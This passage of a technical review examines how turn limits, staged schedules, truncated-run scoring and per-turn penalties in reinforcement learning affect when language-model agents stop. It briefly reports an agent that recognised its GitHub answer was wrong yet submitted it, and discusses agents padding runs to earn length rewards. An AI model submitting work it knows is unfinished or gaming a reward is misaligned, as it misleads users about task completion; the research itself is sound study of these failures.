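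The agent trained with a limit of 5 turns learned fastest, but its success rate later fell. In the test it often stopped too early, even though it could take six times as many turns as in training. The agent with a limit of 20 learned much more slowly. At first it picked up habits such as going back or trying random links, because those actions had appeared in successful runs, and it took several rounds to recover. Its runs grew longer during training. The higher limit helped in the content management system, where tasks require exploration, but made little difference on the forum.

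A low limit also gives the agent less data to learn from, as Shen and colleagues point out, because fewer runs succeed and each success is shorter. A hundred 4-turn successes contain 400 actions, compared with 1,200 in a hundred 12-turn successes. The 5-turn agent may therefore have stopped early because it overfitted a small set of easy tasks, rather than because those tasks were short. Lowering the learning rate reduced the fall in performance, which fits this explanation. A fairer comparison would give every agent the same number of successful actions, although the low-limit agent's actions would still come from easier tasks.

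The agents could have learned to decide when to stop by counting their past actions. To save space, the harness showed them only the three most recent pages, but it kept the full list of actions. Shen and colleagues did not test whether the agents used this count.

### A fixed limit against a rising one

The larger experiment used WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites such as Amazon, GitHub and Allrecipes. Shen and colleagues had a model write 128,000 practice tasks, and a second model judged which attempts succeeded. They trained one agent with a limit of 10 turns, one with a limit of 30, and one with a limit that rose from 10 to 20 and then to 30. They repeated the comparison on the full set of 812 WebArena tasks, with new agents and 11,000 practice tasks. All the agents could take up to 30 turns in the tests.

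| Turn limit in training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Fixed at 10 | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Fixed at 30 | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

Agents trained with the same turn limit as the test did worse on both benchmarks than agents trained with a third of that limit. On WebVoyager, agents trained with the full limit also did worse than agents with no reinforcement learning. A developer who expects agents to take 30 turns in deployment can't simply set the training limit to 30 from the start.

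After each round of WebVoyager training, Shen and colleagues measured the average length of runs on held-out tasks. Runs grew steadily shorter when the limit was fixed at 10 turns. When it was fixed at 30, they lengthened sharply early in training while performance suffered. With the rising limit, runs shortened at first and then lengthened once the limit had reached 30. The agent then went back to earlier pages and started new searches more often, and it wrote less reasoning before each action.

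These curves are the best evidence that the turn limit affects how long an agent chooses to work, but they don't show that the agents learned to stop at a particular length. The agent with a limit of 10 became more successful than the untrained model while its runs shortened, so some of the turns it dropped were probably unnecessary. The filter would also shorten runs even if the agent didn't count turns. Among several attempts at one task, the shorter ones are more likely to finish within 10 turns, so the model learns from those, and its next attempts are shorter still.

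The results for individual websites suggest that the rising limit made the agent worse on some sites. The agent trained with it scored 57.1% on Allrecipes, compared with 25.7% for the agent with a limit of 10, but it scored lower on Amazon (48.3% against 74.1%) and GitHub (45.2% against 70.9%). Each site has only about 33 tasks, but the gaps on Amazon and GitHub still amount to eight or nine tasks each. Shen and colleagues found the agent leaving a site to search the web when the site's own filters and sorting would have been enough, which is over-extension or something close to it.

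The same agent did adapt to some tasks. When asked to find the baking temperature for an apple pie recipe with at least four stars and more than 50 reviews, it opened one recipe but could not close a pop-up, tried another that gave no temperature, and returned to the list to find a third. Earlier in training, it had kept retrying the first recipe. When asked to find the top trending machine-learning project on GitHub, it went straight to the right menu.

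Another of the agent's failures is harder to explain by length. Asked to find a GitHub project created in 2022, the agent found a project, wrote that it "was created in 2021, not 2022", and submitted it anyway. It had correctly recognized that the task was unfinished but still stopped, much as Greenblatt described with Opus 4.5. Raising the turn limit during training had not eliminated this kind of stop.

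### Asking the agent to check again

Before training the agent, Shen and colleagues tried a simpler way to lengthen runs. When the agent gave an answer, the harness prompted it to look at the page again and either confirm the answer or carry on. The agent changed its action about a quarter of the time. In one case, it had found the address it was supposed to change, and after the prompt it realised that displaying the address was not enough and went on to edit it.

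One such check raised the success rate on the 62 test tasks from 23.8% to 26.1%, and repeated checks raised it to about 28%. Making the agent reason for longer before each action gave 24.8%, and a majority vote among several proposed actions gave 25.0%. These gaps amount to one or two tasks, too few to rank the methods. Checking also lowered the success rate on the map tasks, and an agent that had to check repeatedly sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

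The check is more informative as a measurement. Shen and colleagues applied it to versions of the rising-limit agent saved at different points in its training. It helped the early versions most and the later ones only modestly, which they attribute to the early versions' stronger tendency to stop prematurely. The later versions may also have made fewer mistakes of any kind, so the check had fewer to catch. To distinguish between these explanations, an evaluator could record how often each version reverses its decision to stop when the task is unfinished, and how often when it is finished. A developer could do this during training with little extra compute. If an agent reverses a growing share of its stops on unfinished tasks, the training is probably making it more likely to stop too early.

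### When the limit barely matters

The limit hardly affects some other agents. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions by searching a local copy of Wikipedia. It used four training algorithms, each with limits of 4, 8, 16 and 32 turns, and tested every trained agent at all four limits. One of the algorithms, Search-R1, rewards only a correct final answer, while the other three also assign credit to individual steps. The table gives the average number of searches per question, with the share of correct answers in brackets, when the agents could take up to 32 turns in the test.

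| Algorithm | Trained at 4 | Trained at 8 | Trained at 16 | Trained at 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 1.73 (49.5%) | 4.01 (44.8%) | 2.52 (37.9%) | 5.40 (43.3%) |
| GiGPO | 1.61 (47.3%) | 1.42 (43.3%) | 1.55 (44.9%) | 1.41 (42.3%) |
| IGPO | 3.00 (48.9%) | 2.70 (45.2%) | 2.95 (42.4%) | 2.16 (44.9%) |
| Tree-GRPO | 2.07 (44.7%) | 2.04 (45.0%) | 1.73 (42.6%) | 2.54 (44.3%) |

(The main text of the paper gives higher averages for agents trained at 32 turns, about 8 searches for Search-R1 and IGPO and 4 for the other two. The detailed results, used here, don't support those figures.)

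The number of searches climbs steeply with the training limit only for Search-R1, and even there the agent trained at 16 is out of order. If agents learned to work for a fixed share of their training limit, the other algorithms would show a steep climb too. Each figure seems to come from a single trained agent, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the pattern. The algorithm made at least as much difference as the limit. Zhao and colleagues suggest that GiGPO discourages searching because its discounting favours actions close to the end of a run, while IGPO encourages it by rewarding each search that makes the right answer more likely.

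The turn limit had little effect largely because an agent can answer nearly all of the questions within eight searches, so a limit of 16 or 32 rarely cuts off a run that was going well. Allowing more turns in testing than in training changed the score by about half a point at most, which could mean that the agents had learned to stop early or that they had nothing left to find. Distinguishing between these explanations would require harder questions.

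One of the sixteen agents does look rigid. The IGPO agent trained with a limit of 4 turns averaged 3.00 searches at every test limit. Three was apparently the most that a limit of 4 allowed, because the Search-R1 agent that usually made four searches averaged 2.96 under that limit. The IGPO agent had evidently learned to use its full allowance. IGPO's reward for each search explains that, but not why the agent still made only three searches when the limit was 32. A length prior inherited from the training limit could explain this behavior, although the agent was also among the most accurate, and three searches may simply suit these questions.

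Reducing the turn limit after training can sharply reduce accuracy. The Search-R1 agent trained with a limit of 8 turns answered 44.3% of questions correctly under that limit but only 21.0% under a limit of 4, where it often ran out of turns before answering. The agent trained with a limit of 4 answered 49.5% correctly under that same limit, so the first agent had come to rely on extra searches that the questions did not require. The lower limit barely affected the GiGPO agents, which searched less.

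Kim and colleagues (ICML 2026) report that agents trained on shorter horizons can generalise to longer ones. An agent that decided when to stop mainly by turn number could not generalise this way, so the finding is evidence against a rigid length prior. The finding is compatible with a weaker prior, which would make an agent somewhat too likely to stop early on long tasks but still let it finish many of them.

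### Raising the limit in stages

If a low limit teaches agents to stop early and a high one teaches them to wander, a developer can start low and raise the limit as the agent improves. Shen and colleagues compared two schedules on the smaller WebArena test. With a starting limit h₀ and a maximum H, the limits in successive rounds are

additive: min(h₀ + i, H) for i = 0, 1, 2, …

multiplicative: min(h₀ × i, H) for i = 1, 2, 3, …

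Despite their names, the additive and multiplicative schedules both raise the turn limit linearly until it reaches the maximum. With a start of 10 and a maximum of 30, the additive schedule goes 10, 11, 12 and so on, while the multiplicative one goes 10, 20, 30 and then stays at 30. The multiplicative schedule led to a success rate of 32.25%, compared with 29.50% for the additive one.

Shen and colleagues suggest that earlier exposure to long runs kept the agent from settling into shortcuts. But training lasted only ten rounds, so the additive schedule ended at 19 turns, while the multiplicative schedule reached 30. Their average limits were 14.5 and 27 turns. An agent trained with a fixed limit of 20 scored nearly three points below the multiplicative schedule, about the same as the additive one. The comparison may therefore show only that a final limit of 30 works better than one of about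 20. The gap between the two schedules also amounts to fewer than two of the 62 test tasks.

ScalingInter-RL, which Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, introduced, applies the same idea with standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, in which failed runs also affect the model. Training proceeds in phases. The limit stays constant within a phase and rises by a set amount at the start of the next one, so that

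h(next phase) = h(current phase) + δ.

The developer chooses the starting limit, the increment δ and the length of a phase in advance. Xi and colleagues based the phase boundaries on the total number of training steps and did not tune them extensively.

They based the design on a comparison of fixed turn limits on search tasks. An agent with a limit of 10 turns did better at first than one with a limit of 5, but its performance soon collapsed. The agent with a limit of 5 learned steadily and then stopped improving. In the WebVoyager experiment, by contrast, 10 turns was the shorter limit, and training with it was stable. The effect of a limit therefore depends mostly on how many turns the tasks need and what the agent can already do.

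Across five kinds of task, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the staged limit beat the same model trained without it.

| Tasks | Without stages | With stages |
|---|---|---|
| Web navigation (WebArena) | 22.0% | 26.0% |
| Search questions | 34.0% | 38.3% |
| Crafting game | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| Simulated rooms | 92.2% | 96.7% |
| Simulated science experiments | 50.5% | 57.0% |

Xi and colleagues did not count early stops, so the gains could come from better skills at every turn. Their examples include failures to stop in time and failures from stopping too early. On websites, the trained agent reached the right page and then kept clicking, hovering and scrolling needlessly. In one science task that required examining all the available animals, it looked only at a chameleon egg and ended the run.

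*Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied a staged limit to much longer runs. Its agent answers research questions by searching the web and inspecting images. The limit was 25 turns for training steps 1 to 5, 50 turns for steps 6 to 15, and 75 turns for steps 16 to 25. Starting with a low limit saved time while the agent was still weak. Collecting the runs for one training step took an average of 14.8 minutes in the first stage and 25.3 minutes afterwards.

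The agent averaged 14.3 tool calls per run in the first five training steps and 21.7 in the last five, an increase of about half, while its limit tripled. Before reinforcement learning, the model had learned from about 27,000 demonstrations that averaged about 25 useful rounds of evidence-gathering. Its runs stayed much closer to that length than to the limit of 75. The model may have learned when to stop from the demonstrations, or the questions may need about 20 calls. Tai and colleagues did not vary the length of the demonstrations, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

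Tai and colleagues also trained an agent with a limit of 75 turns from the start. At first it did about as well as an agent with a limit of 25, and then it got worse. This looks like the collapse that Xi and colleagues saw, but this run also differed from the main run in other ways. A stronger model guided the main run for only the first five training steps but continued to guide the comparison run, and the agent with a limit of 25 also declined when the guidance lasted ten steps. The main run had a further advantage near the end, when Tai and colleagues went back to an earlier version of the model and resumed training with settings that encouraged more varied behavior.

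A high average can also hide the runs for which the limit matters. The final agent scored 42.3% on one benchmark with a limit of 75 rounds of tool calls, and 35.7% in the formal test, with a limit of 50. The formal test also blocked pages that publish the benchmark's answers, which may explain part of the difference. If the limit caused most of it, long runs were a minority but produced a good share of the successes.

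### Letting successful runs set the limit

All these schedules can only raise the limit, and the developer has to guess its final value. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) first tested how much a wrong guess matters. They trained agents with fixed limits from 10 to 80 turns on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email, shopping and payments. With a limit of 10, agents succeeded at least once in eight attempts on about 17% of tasks, and with a limit of 30, on about 60%. Limits between 30 and 60 gave roughly the same result, but higher limits used more resources. On BFCL, a benchmark of multi-step function calls, results were roughly the same for limits between 20 and 50.

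Their controller tries to find this plateau during training. After every training step it does the following:

1. It adds the lengths of the new successful runs to a list and keeps the latest 100.
2. Once the list has at least 20 entries, it finds their 90th percentile, the length that 90% of the successes did not exceed.
3. It adds a fixed margin to get a target and keeps the target between 5 and 50 turns.
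4. It moves the current limit part of the way towards the target.

If K is the current limit, P the percentile, m the margin and a the smoothing factor, then

K(new) = (1 − a) × K + a × (P + m).

Take an invented case with a limit of 50, a percentile of 18, a margin of 4 and a smoothing factor of 0.2. The target is 22, and the new limit is

0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 22 = 44.4.

If the percentile stays at 18, the next update sets the limit to 39.9, and after ten updates it is about 25. The smoothing keeps a few unusually short runs from cutting the limit abruptly. Using the 90th percentile rather than the maximum similarly reduces the effect of one very long success.

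Starting too low is more of a problem than starting too high. A run that reaches the limit without finishing counts as a failure, so no success can be longer than the current limit, and neither can the percentile. Only the margin can push the limit up. In the earlier example, three equally common kinds of task need 4, 8 and 16 turns. If the limit starts at 10, all the successes take 4 or 8 turns and the percentile is 8. A margin of 4 makes the target 12, and the limit settles there because the agent can't finish a 16-turn task in 12 turns. If the limit starts at 50, the successes include 16-turn tasks, and the limit settles at 20 with the same margin.

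A margin of 10 solves this case. The target becomes 18, and with a smoothing factor of 0.2 the limit passes 16 after seven updates. The longest tasks then begin to succeed, which raises the percentile to 16 and the target to 26. In general, the margin has to be large enough to reach the next group of tasks, and the developer may not know in advance how large that is.

When the number of turns that tasks need varies smoothly, the margin can determine the final limit almost by itself. Suppose the tasks are spread evenly from those needing 1 turn to those needing 100, and the agent solves every task for which it has enough turns. The 90th percentile of the successes is then about 90% of the limit. The limit stops changing when the margin equals the remaining 10%, so for the same tasks, a margin of 4 leads to a limit of 40 turns and a margin of 10 leads to a limit of 100.

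Zhang and colleagues used a margin of 10 and a smoothing factor of 0.1, and the controller settled within the plateau from starting limits of both 10 and 50. Without a margin, the limit shrank to about 7 turns and the agent succeeded on only 15.4% of AppWorld tasks, compared with 39.5% at a margin of 10. The success rate was 12.1% at a margin of 5, 25.9% at 15 and 33.1% at 20. The choice of margin seems to matter more than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They attribute the differences between neighbouring margins to ordinary variation between training runs, but repeated runs of the main methods typically differed by only 2 or 3 percentage points.

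The limit can also get stuck because the complete published algorithm rounds it down to a whole number at every update. With a margin of 10 and a smoothing factor of 0.1, a limit that starts low can rise by at most one turn per update, and only if the percentile equals the limit. If the percentile is one turn lower, the new value is 0.9 above the old one and rounding removes the gain. With the values in the invented example, the largest possible rise is 0.8, so the limit could never go up. A developer should store the unrounded value and round it only when a run begins.

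Zhang and colleagues compared the controller against fixed limits and against schedules modelled on the two earlier methods. The table gives average success rates for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Turn limit in training | AppWorld | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5% | 66.9% |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1% | 60.4% |
| 15, 20, 30, then 50 | 37.3% | 55.8% |
| Steady rise from 10 to 50 | 36.2% | 69.1% |
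| Set by the controller | 39.5% | 71.6% |

The controller's lead over the best schedule is about 2 points on each benchmark, which is no larger than the variation between repeated runs. With a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, the controller reached 77.9% and the best schedule 67.5%, but each figure comes from a single training run. Which of the two schedules scores higher depends on the benchmark, and the same is true of the two fixed limits. This supports adjusting the limit to the tasks, though the best way to do so remains unclear.

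The controller can keep an agent from unlearning a habit of stopping early, and its success rates would not reveal this. It uses the length of successful runs to estimate how many turns the tasks require. If an agent already tends to quit early, it fails long tasks and its successful runs are short. The controller then lowers the turn limit, which removes the long runs that might have corrected the habit. A developer can guard against this by checking how the failed runs ended. If many ended in early stops, that would be a reason to keep the limit unchanged and examine those stops.

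### Do schedules change when agents stop, or only how long they work?

Raising the turn limit over the course of training could improve an agent in two ways. It might teach the agent to decide when to stop based on the state of the task, so that it works for 5 turns or 50 as needed. Or it might make the agent less likely to stop at any given turn, which raises the score when most failures come from quitting early. The second change would only replace one learned length with another, and the agent would start to work too long on short tasks.

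The existing results contain signs that the agent both adapts to the task and shifts towards longer work in general. When it backtracked through the apple pie recipes but went directly to GitHub's trending page, it was responding to the task. Its losses on Amazon and GitHub, and its longer runs after the limit rose, look more like a general shift. The average scores favour raising the limit in stages, but we can't tell from them which change produced the improvement. For now, it is safer to assume that a schedule changes the typical length of an agent's runs, and to treat any improvement in its judgment as unproven.

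The comparison proposed earlier could tell the two apart if it included finished tasks as well as unfinished ones. It gives copies trained with different limits the same recorded histories. The invented figures below show how often each copy stops at its next turn. The last column gives the difference in log-odds between the finished and unfinished tasks.

| Training | Stops when unfinished | Stops when finished | Difference in log-odds |
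|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 10 | 12% | 80% | 3.38 |
| Rising limit, first possible result | 4% | 55% | 3.38 |
| Rising limit, second possible result | 4% | 80% | 4.56 |

The rising limit cuts early stops by two thirds in both possible results. In the first result, the agent also keeps going 45% of the time after the task is finished. The difference in log-odds is unchanged, so the agent has only become less likely to stop, and is no better at telling finished work from unfinished work. In the second result, it has become better at telling them apart.

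The longest histories should extend well past the training limits. For copies trained with limits between 10 and 30 turns, for example, the histories could end at turns 8, 15, 25 and 40. If a copy had learned a particular length, its chance of stopping would jump near its own limit, while other copies given the same histories would show no jump there. The prompt should not mention a limit, and the actual limit in the test should be high enough that the copies never reach it.

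To keep differences in skill from affecting the comparison, the evaluator can choose unfinished histories in which only one easy action remains, such as saving a form that the agent has already filled in. Every copy knows how to do this, so if the copy trained with a limit of 10 turns declares the task finished at turn 25 and the others save the form, lack of skill is a poor explanation. None of the experiments with turn limits described here includes this comparison, although the agents they produced would be enough to run it.

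## Scoring unfinished runs and charging for length

A developer who sets a turn limit also has to decide how to score the runs that reach it. These runs have neither succeeded nor failed, but training software often scores them as failures. Some developers also subtract reward for every turn, to save time and money. Both decisions change how much reward the agent can expect from continuing during training, so they can make it stop at the wrong time even when the turn limit suits the tasks.

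### How a time limit distorts estimates of value

This problem is older than language-model agents. In reinforcement learning for robots and games, developers often train a value model alongside the agent, which estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from its current state. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount of 0.99, a reward loses 1% of its worth for each step of delay. Suppose that a simulated robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, and that it could stay upright forever. The value of being upright is then

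1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.

Developers usually reset a simulation after a fixed number of steps so that the robot can practise from many starting points. If the software records the reset as a true ending, it counts no reward after that point. It then gives the last state before the limit a value of 1 instead of 100, even though the robot is standing just as securely as before.

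Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this error and tested two remedies. A value model that can't see the clock receives contradictory targets for the same state, and it learns an average of them. With a limit of 100 steps, one update in 100 leaves out the future, and the estimate V settles where

V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V,

which gives about 50, half the true value. (One factor of 0.99 is the discount, and the other is the chance that the limit has not arrived.) The error also grows as the agent improves, because a robot that falls less often reaches the limit more often. Some of the agents that Pardo and colleagues trained learned normally at first and then levelled off, which they attribute to this effect.

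The right remedy depends on whether the limit is part of the real task. If it exists only to make training convenient, the software should add the value model's estimate of what would have followed:

- at a true ending, the target is r
- at a cut-off, and at every other step, the target is r + 0.99 × V(next state)

Here r is the reward for the step. In the example, the target at the cut-off becomes 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, which is the correct value. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping. If the time limit is part of the task, the developer should instead show the agent how much time is left, so that it can value the same state differently early on and just before the end.

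In a small grid world, this choice changed what agents learned. Three agents trained on three-step runs, with a goal worth 50 points in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. They lost 1 point for each move. The standard agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it was too far away to reach. The agent that saw the remaining time stayed still when it could reach neither goal. The agent trained with bootstrapping headed for the goal worth 50 from everywhere, which is the best policy if the real task has no time limit.

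The most relevant experiment for length priors used a simulated one-legged robot. When it could see the time left in a 300-step episode, it learned to gain a little distance by throwing itself forward at the end and falling. With bootstrapping, a robot that had trained on episodes of only 200 steps kept hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Training on short episodes therefore doesn't necessarily produce an agent that fails in longer ones. But the robot had no option to stop, and hopping is much the same at step 200,000 as at step 200. The later stages of a long software project require skills that an agent can't practise in the early ones.

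Both remedies apply to a language-model agent with a value model. If users will run the agent with a limit of 50 turns, it should see how many turns remain and learn to hand in its best work before they run out. If users will let it work for hours but training episodes stop at 50 turns, the developer should estimate the value of continuing past that limit. Otherwise, the agent will learn that work near turn 50 brings no later reward.

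### Training without a value model

Many developers train language-model agents without a value model. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), runs the agent on the same task several times and compares each run's score with the group's average. The difference is the run's advantage. Training makes the outputs in a run more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if negative. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO gives every turn in a run the same advantage.

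Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times. Three runs succeed and score 1, while five reach the turn limit and score 0. Subtracting the average score of 0.375 gives each successful run an advantage of 0.625 and each cut-off run an advantage of −0.375. A run cut off after 50 turns contains 50 decisions to continue and none to stop, and training discourages all 50.

Suppose the three successful runs end at turn 10. Before then, all eight runs are continuing, and the pressures for and against continuing balance because 3 × 0.625 equals 5 × 0.375. After turn 10, only the cut-off runs remain, so every update at those turns pushes against continuing. Training therefore discourages the agent from working past the length of its successful runs, which is one way a length prior can form. The effect on stopping is weaker than these numbers suggest, since some of the lost probability goes to other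 ways of continuing rather than to stopping.

Two projects leave these runs out of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. *SKYRL-AGENT* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a software-repair agent with a limit of 50 turns and 32,000 tokens. *VSearcher* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to search the web with text and images, using up to 30 tool calls. Both still include the cut-off runs in the group's average. Without the five zeros, the average in the example would be 1, the successes would have no advantage, and the agent would learn nothing from the task.

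Cao and colleagues say they exclude cut-off runs to avoid biasing the model against runs with more actions. During training, their agent's average run grew from 18 turns to 25, and its success rate on a standard set of software repairs rose from 24.4% to 39.4%. These results fit that rationale, but the exclusion can't account for all of the improvement. Cao and colleagues also gave the agent a better search tool, and their harness warned it when its turns were nearly used up, which resembles the remedy of showing the time left. Both projects had a sensible rationale for the exclusion, but its separate effect remains unmeasured.

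### What exclusion leaves unpunished

An agent that keeps going until the limit without answering is no longer penalized, but an agent that gives a wrong answer still is. The table shows the advantages in a hypothetical group of three successes, two wrong answers and three runs cut off at the limit.

| Treatment of cut-offs | Success | Wrong answer | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score them 0 | +0.63 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
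| Score them 0 but exclude them from the loss | +0.63 | −0.38 | no effect |
| Exclude them from the average as well | +0.40 | −0.60 | no effect |
| Score them at their estimated chance of success, here 50% | +0.44 | −0.56 | −0.06 |

With either form of exclusion, training discourages wrong answers but not endless work. An agent that is unsure of its answer could learn to keep searching until the limit. This would look like persistence in training, but in deployment, where the limit may be much higher or absent, the agent would keep working for too long.

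The last row applies bootstrapping to a group. The developer could estimate the chance of success by letting a sample of cut-off runs continue past the limit. This takes extra compute, but it distinguishes a run that was close to succeeding from one that was repeating itself without making progress. On tasks with a running score, the developer could instead grade the work as it stands at the cut-off, which takes less compute but leaves out anything the run would have gained later.

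The Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team (2026), in *SearchArt*, compared the tool calls in its successful training runs, failed runs and runs that overflowed the context window without an answer. Many of the overlong runs wandered through repetitive searches that found little, and faults in the search tools did not explain this. The team therefore penalised redundant searching instead of excluding every overlong run, so that the agent could still learn from long runs that were making progress. The logs are evidence of why runs became too long, but they do not establish how much the penalty helped.

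### What a price per turn teaches

A length penalty directly discourages wandering, but it also penalizes useful work. It was the first cause Greenblatt suspected for early stops on large tasks, and a simple model shows how it could produce them.

Suppose that the chance of having a correct solution after t turns is 1 − exp(−t/T), where T measures how long the task is. After T turns, the chance is 63%. Success is worth 1, each turn costs c, and the agent can't see whether its solution is correct. It should choose t to maximise

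1 − exp(−t/T) − ct.

One more turn adds about exp(−t/T) / T to the chance of success. The best stopping point is where this gain equals the price:

t* = T ln(1/(cT)).

For a task with T = 10 and a penalty of 0.01 per turn, this gives 10 × ln 10, or about 23 turns, and the agent succeeds 90% of the time. With a penalty of 0.001, it would work for 46 turns and succeed 99% of the time. The higher penalty therefore halves the length of the run and lowers the success rate by nine percentage points. Many developers would accept that trade-off for short tasks.

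Suppose the agent moves to a task with T = 40. It might repeat the length that was best in training, or it might use the length penalty it learned to work out a new stopping point. The table shows the results for both penalties.

| What the agent carries over | Price of 0.01 in training | Price of 0.001 in training |
|---|---|---|
| The stopping length | 23 turns, 44% success | 46 turns, 68% success |
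| Only the price | 37 turns, 60% success | 129 turns, 96% success |

If each turn really reduces the value to the user by 0.001, the agent should work for 129 turns. An agent that stops after 23 has memorised a length from shorter tasks and learned a per-turn penalty ten times too high. Correcting only the memorised length raises its success rate to 60%, while correcting only the penalty raises it to 68%. Only the memorised length is a length prior as defined earlier, because an agent with the wrong penalty still responds to the task but undervalues continuing.

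An agent that has memorised a length needs a different remedy from one that is penalised too heavily for length. Training on tasks of many lengths should weaken a memorised length, but it would leave the penalty too high. Lowering the penalty would fix that, but an agent that had memorised a length would still stop too soon on longer tasks.

A badly set per-turn penalty, c, can also produce behavior that looks like giving up. At the best stopping point, the chance of failure is cT, which grows with the length of the task. With a penalty of 0.01, no task is worth more than about 37 turns. A task with T = 80 is worth only 18 turns, with a 20% chance of success, and a task with T = 100 is not worth starting. Similarly, in the experiment with type errors, the agent quit sooner when it had more errors to fix. A high learned penalty could cause that pattern without any memorised length, though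 nobody has shown that it did.

The result changes if the agent can see when it has succeeded. At T = 40, each turn has about a 2.5% chance of completing the task. The expected reward from that chance exceeds a per-turn penalty of 0.01, so an agent that can run a reliable test should continue until the test passes, however long it takes. An excessive penalty therefore does the most harm on open-ended tasks and on tasks with hidden graders.

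A developer could also scale the length penalty to the task. With a penalty of 0.1/T, the best stopping point is always 2.3 times T, and the chance of success is always 90%. However, T is hard to estimate. The lengths of successful runs are misleading if the agent already quits long tasks, which is also a problem for the controller for turn limits.

### Charging for searches

Wei and colleagues tested different penalties for searching. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, normally with a limit of four turns. Their method uses a value model and rewards each turn separately. A larger model judged the turns, adding 0.1 for correct format and 0.3 for a useful result. It then subtracted 0.1 for every search so far, so the penalty was 0.2 for the second search and 0.3 for the third. A correct final answer was worth 1.

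The table works out the reward for a correctly formatted search under this rule, and under one with a charge three times as high.

| Search | Useful result, charge of 0.1 | Useless result, charge of 0.1 | Useful result, charge of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.3 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Second | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Third | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

The charge of 0.1 gave the highest and steadiest accuracy. A charge of 0.3 made the agent less accurate, perhaps because a useful third search then loses the agent 0.5 and is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by at least 50 percentage points. With no charge, the agent's number of turns was erratic and sometimes excessive.

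When Wei and colleagues raised the turn limit to five or six and kept the lower penalty, accuracy barely changed. A moderate penalty can evidently keep an agent's run lengths stable on short tasks. The same formula would work very badly on long tasks, because the penalties for 30 searches add up to 46.5, while a correct answer earns 1.

### Rewarding a range of lengths

The Huawei team's reward has no price per turn within a broad range. It adds a turn reward to the reward for a correct answer, based on the share of the turn limit that the agent has used. With the team's limit of 100 turns, it works as follows:

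| Turns used | Turn reward |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | rises from −1 to 0 |
| 10–20 | rises from 0 to 1 |
| 20–70 | stays at 1 |
| 70–80 | falls from 1 to 0 |
| 80–100 | falls from 0 to −1 |

Between 20 and 70 turns, only the answer affects the agent's reward, so it can check another source without penalty. The penalties below and above this range discourage hasty answers and endless loops. This scheme suits tasks that vary in length better than a constant penalty for every turn.

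The plateau can still teach an agent a preferred length. An agent that answers a five-turn question in five turns gets a turn reward of −0.75, which it could raise to 1 by adding 15 pointless turns. The plateau's range also depends on the turn limit, not the task. If the developer doubled the limit to 200 and kept the same proportions, the plateau would run from 40 to 140 turns, and an efficient 25-turn run would lose most of its turn reward.

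The published run lengths show no sign that the agent generally padded its runs to 20 turns. On a benchmark of hard web-search questions, the median stayed at 20 turns after the team's training. The mean rose from 34.1 to 37.6 and the 90th percentile from 81.0 to 98.8, so most of the additional work went into runs that were already long. On a Chinese version of the benchmark, the mean rose from 17.2 to 18.5, still below the 20-turn plateau.

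These figures cover the whole training programme, which also included fine-tuning on demonstrations by stronger models. During reinforcement learning, the number of tool calls fell sharply and then levelled off, so the demonstrations may have made the runs longer. The upper penalty also had a limited effect, since a tenth of the test runs lasted at least 98.8 turns, where the turn reward in training would have been about −0.9.

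### Teaching the stop decision with matched examples

Rewards that depend on length affect stopping only indirectly. A developer can instead train the agent directly on the decision, using examples of when to stop and when to continue. If the stopping examples are mostly longer than the continuing ones, though, the agent may learn to use length as a shortcut.

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, designed training data to remove this shortcut. In their main experiment, one model questions a simulated patient, a second model decides after each answer whether to stop, and a third makes the diagnosis. They built the examples in three steps:

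1. They found points where a single question and answer raised the third model's success rate by at least 50%, and labelled these "terminate".
2. They replaced that question and answer with a less informative pair, so that the success rate fell below 30%, and labelled the new version "continue".
3. They had GPT-4o write an explanation for each label.

Both versions of a conversation have the same number of exchanges, so length can't explain why only one should end. This reverses the same-state test described earlier, because the task's state varies while the length stays fixed.

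Liu and colleagues compared the result with ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of unmatched examples. In three sample conversations, the ordinary model became more likely to stop as the conversation grew, apparently regardless of what the patient had said. The model trained on matched pairs was most likely to stop just after an informative answer. Among the experiments on stopping, this comparison comes closest to showing a length prior form during training and then be removed. But three conversations is a small sample, and the model only decided when another model should stop asking questions.

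The broader results support the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues compared each model with a rule that always stopped after that model's average number of questions. A model that responds to the patient's answers should beat this rule, because it can stop sooner in easy cases and later in hard ones. The untrained model and the ordinary fine-tuned model did about as well as the rule on familiar types of cases and worse on 200 skin-disease cases, a type new to them. The model trained on the matched examples beat the rule on both sets, although by less on the skin diseases. Evaluators of other agents could use the same comparison, since it doesn't require estimating the best stopping point.

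The effect of the explanations is less certain. Liu and colleagues tested whether models could tell complete conversations from altered ones. The model trained on matched pairs alone was right 84.9% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the model that also learned from explanations and 56.7% for the untrained model. The explanations did make the stop decisions smoother and improve the overall results. Liu and colleagues argue that the explanations also produced more general internal representations, but the test set behind this claim was too small to settle it.

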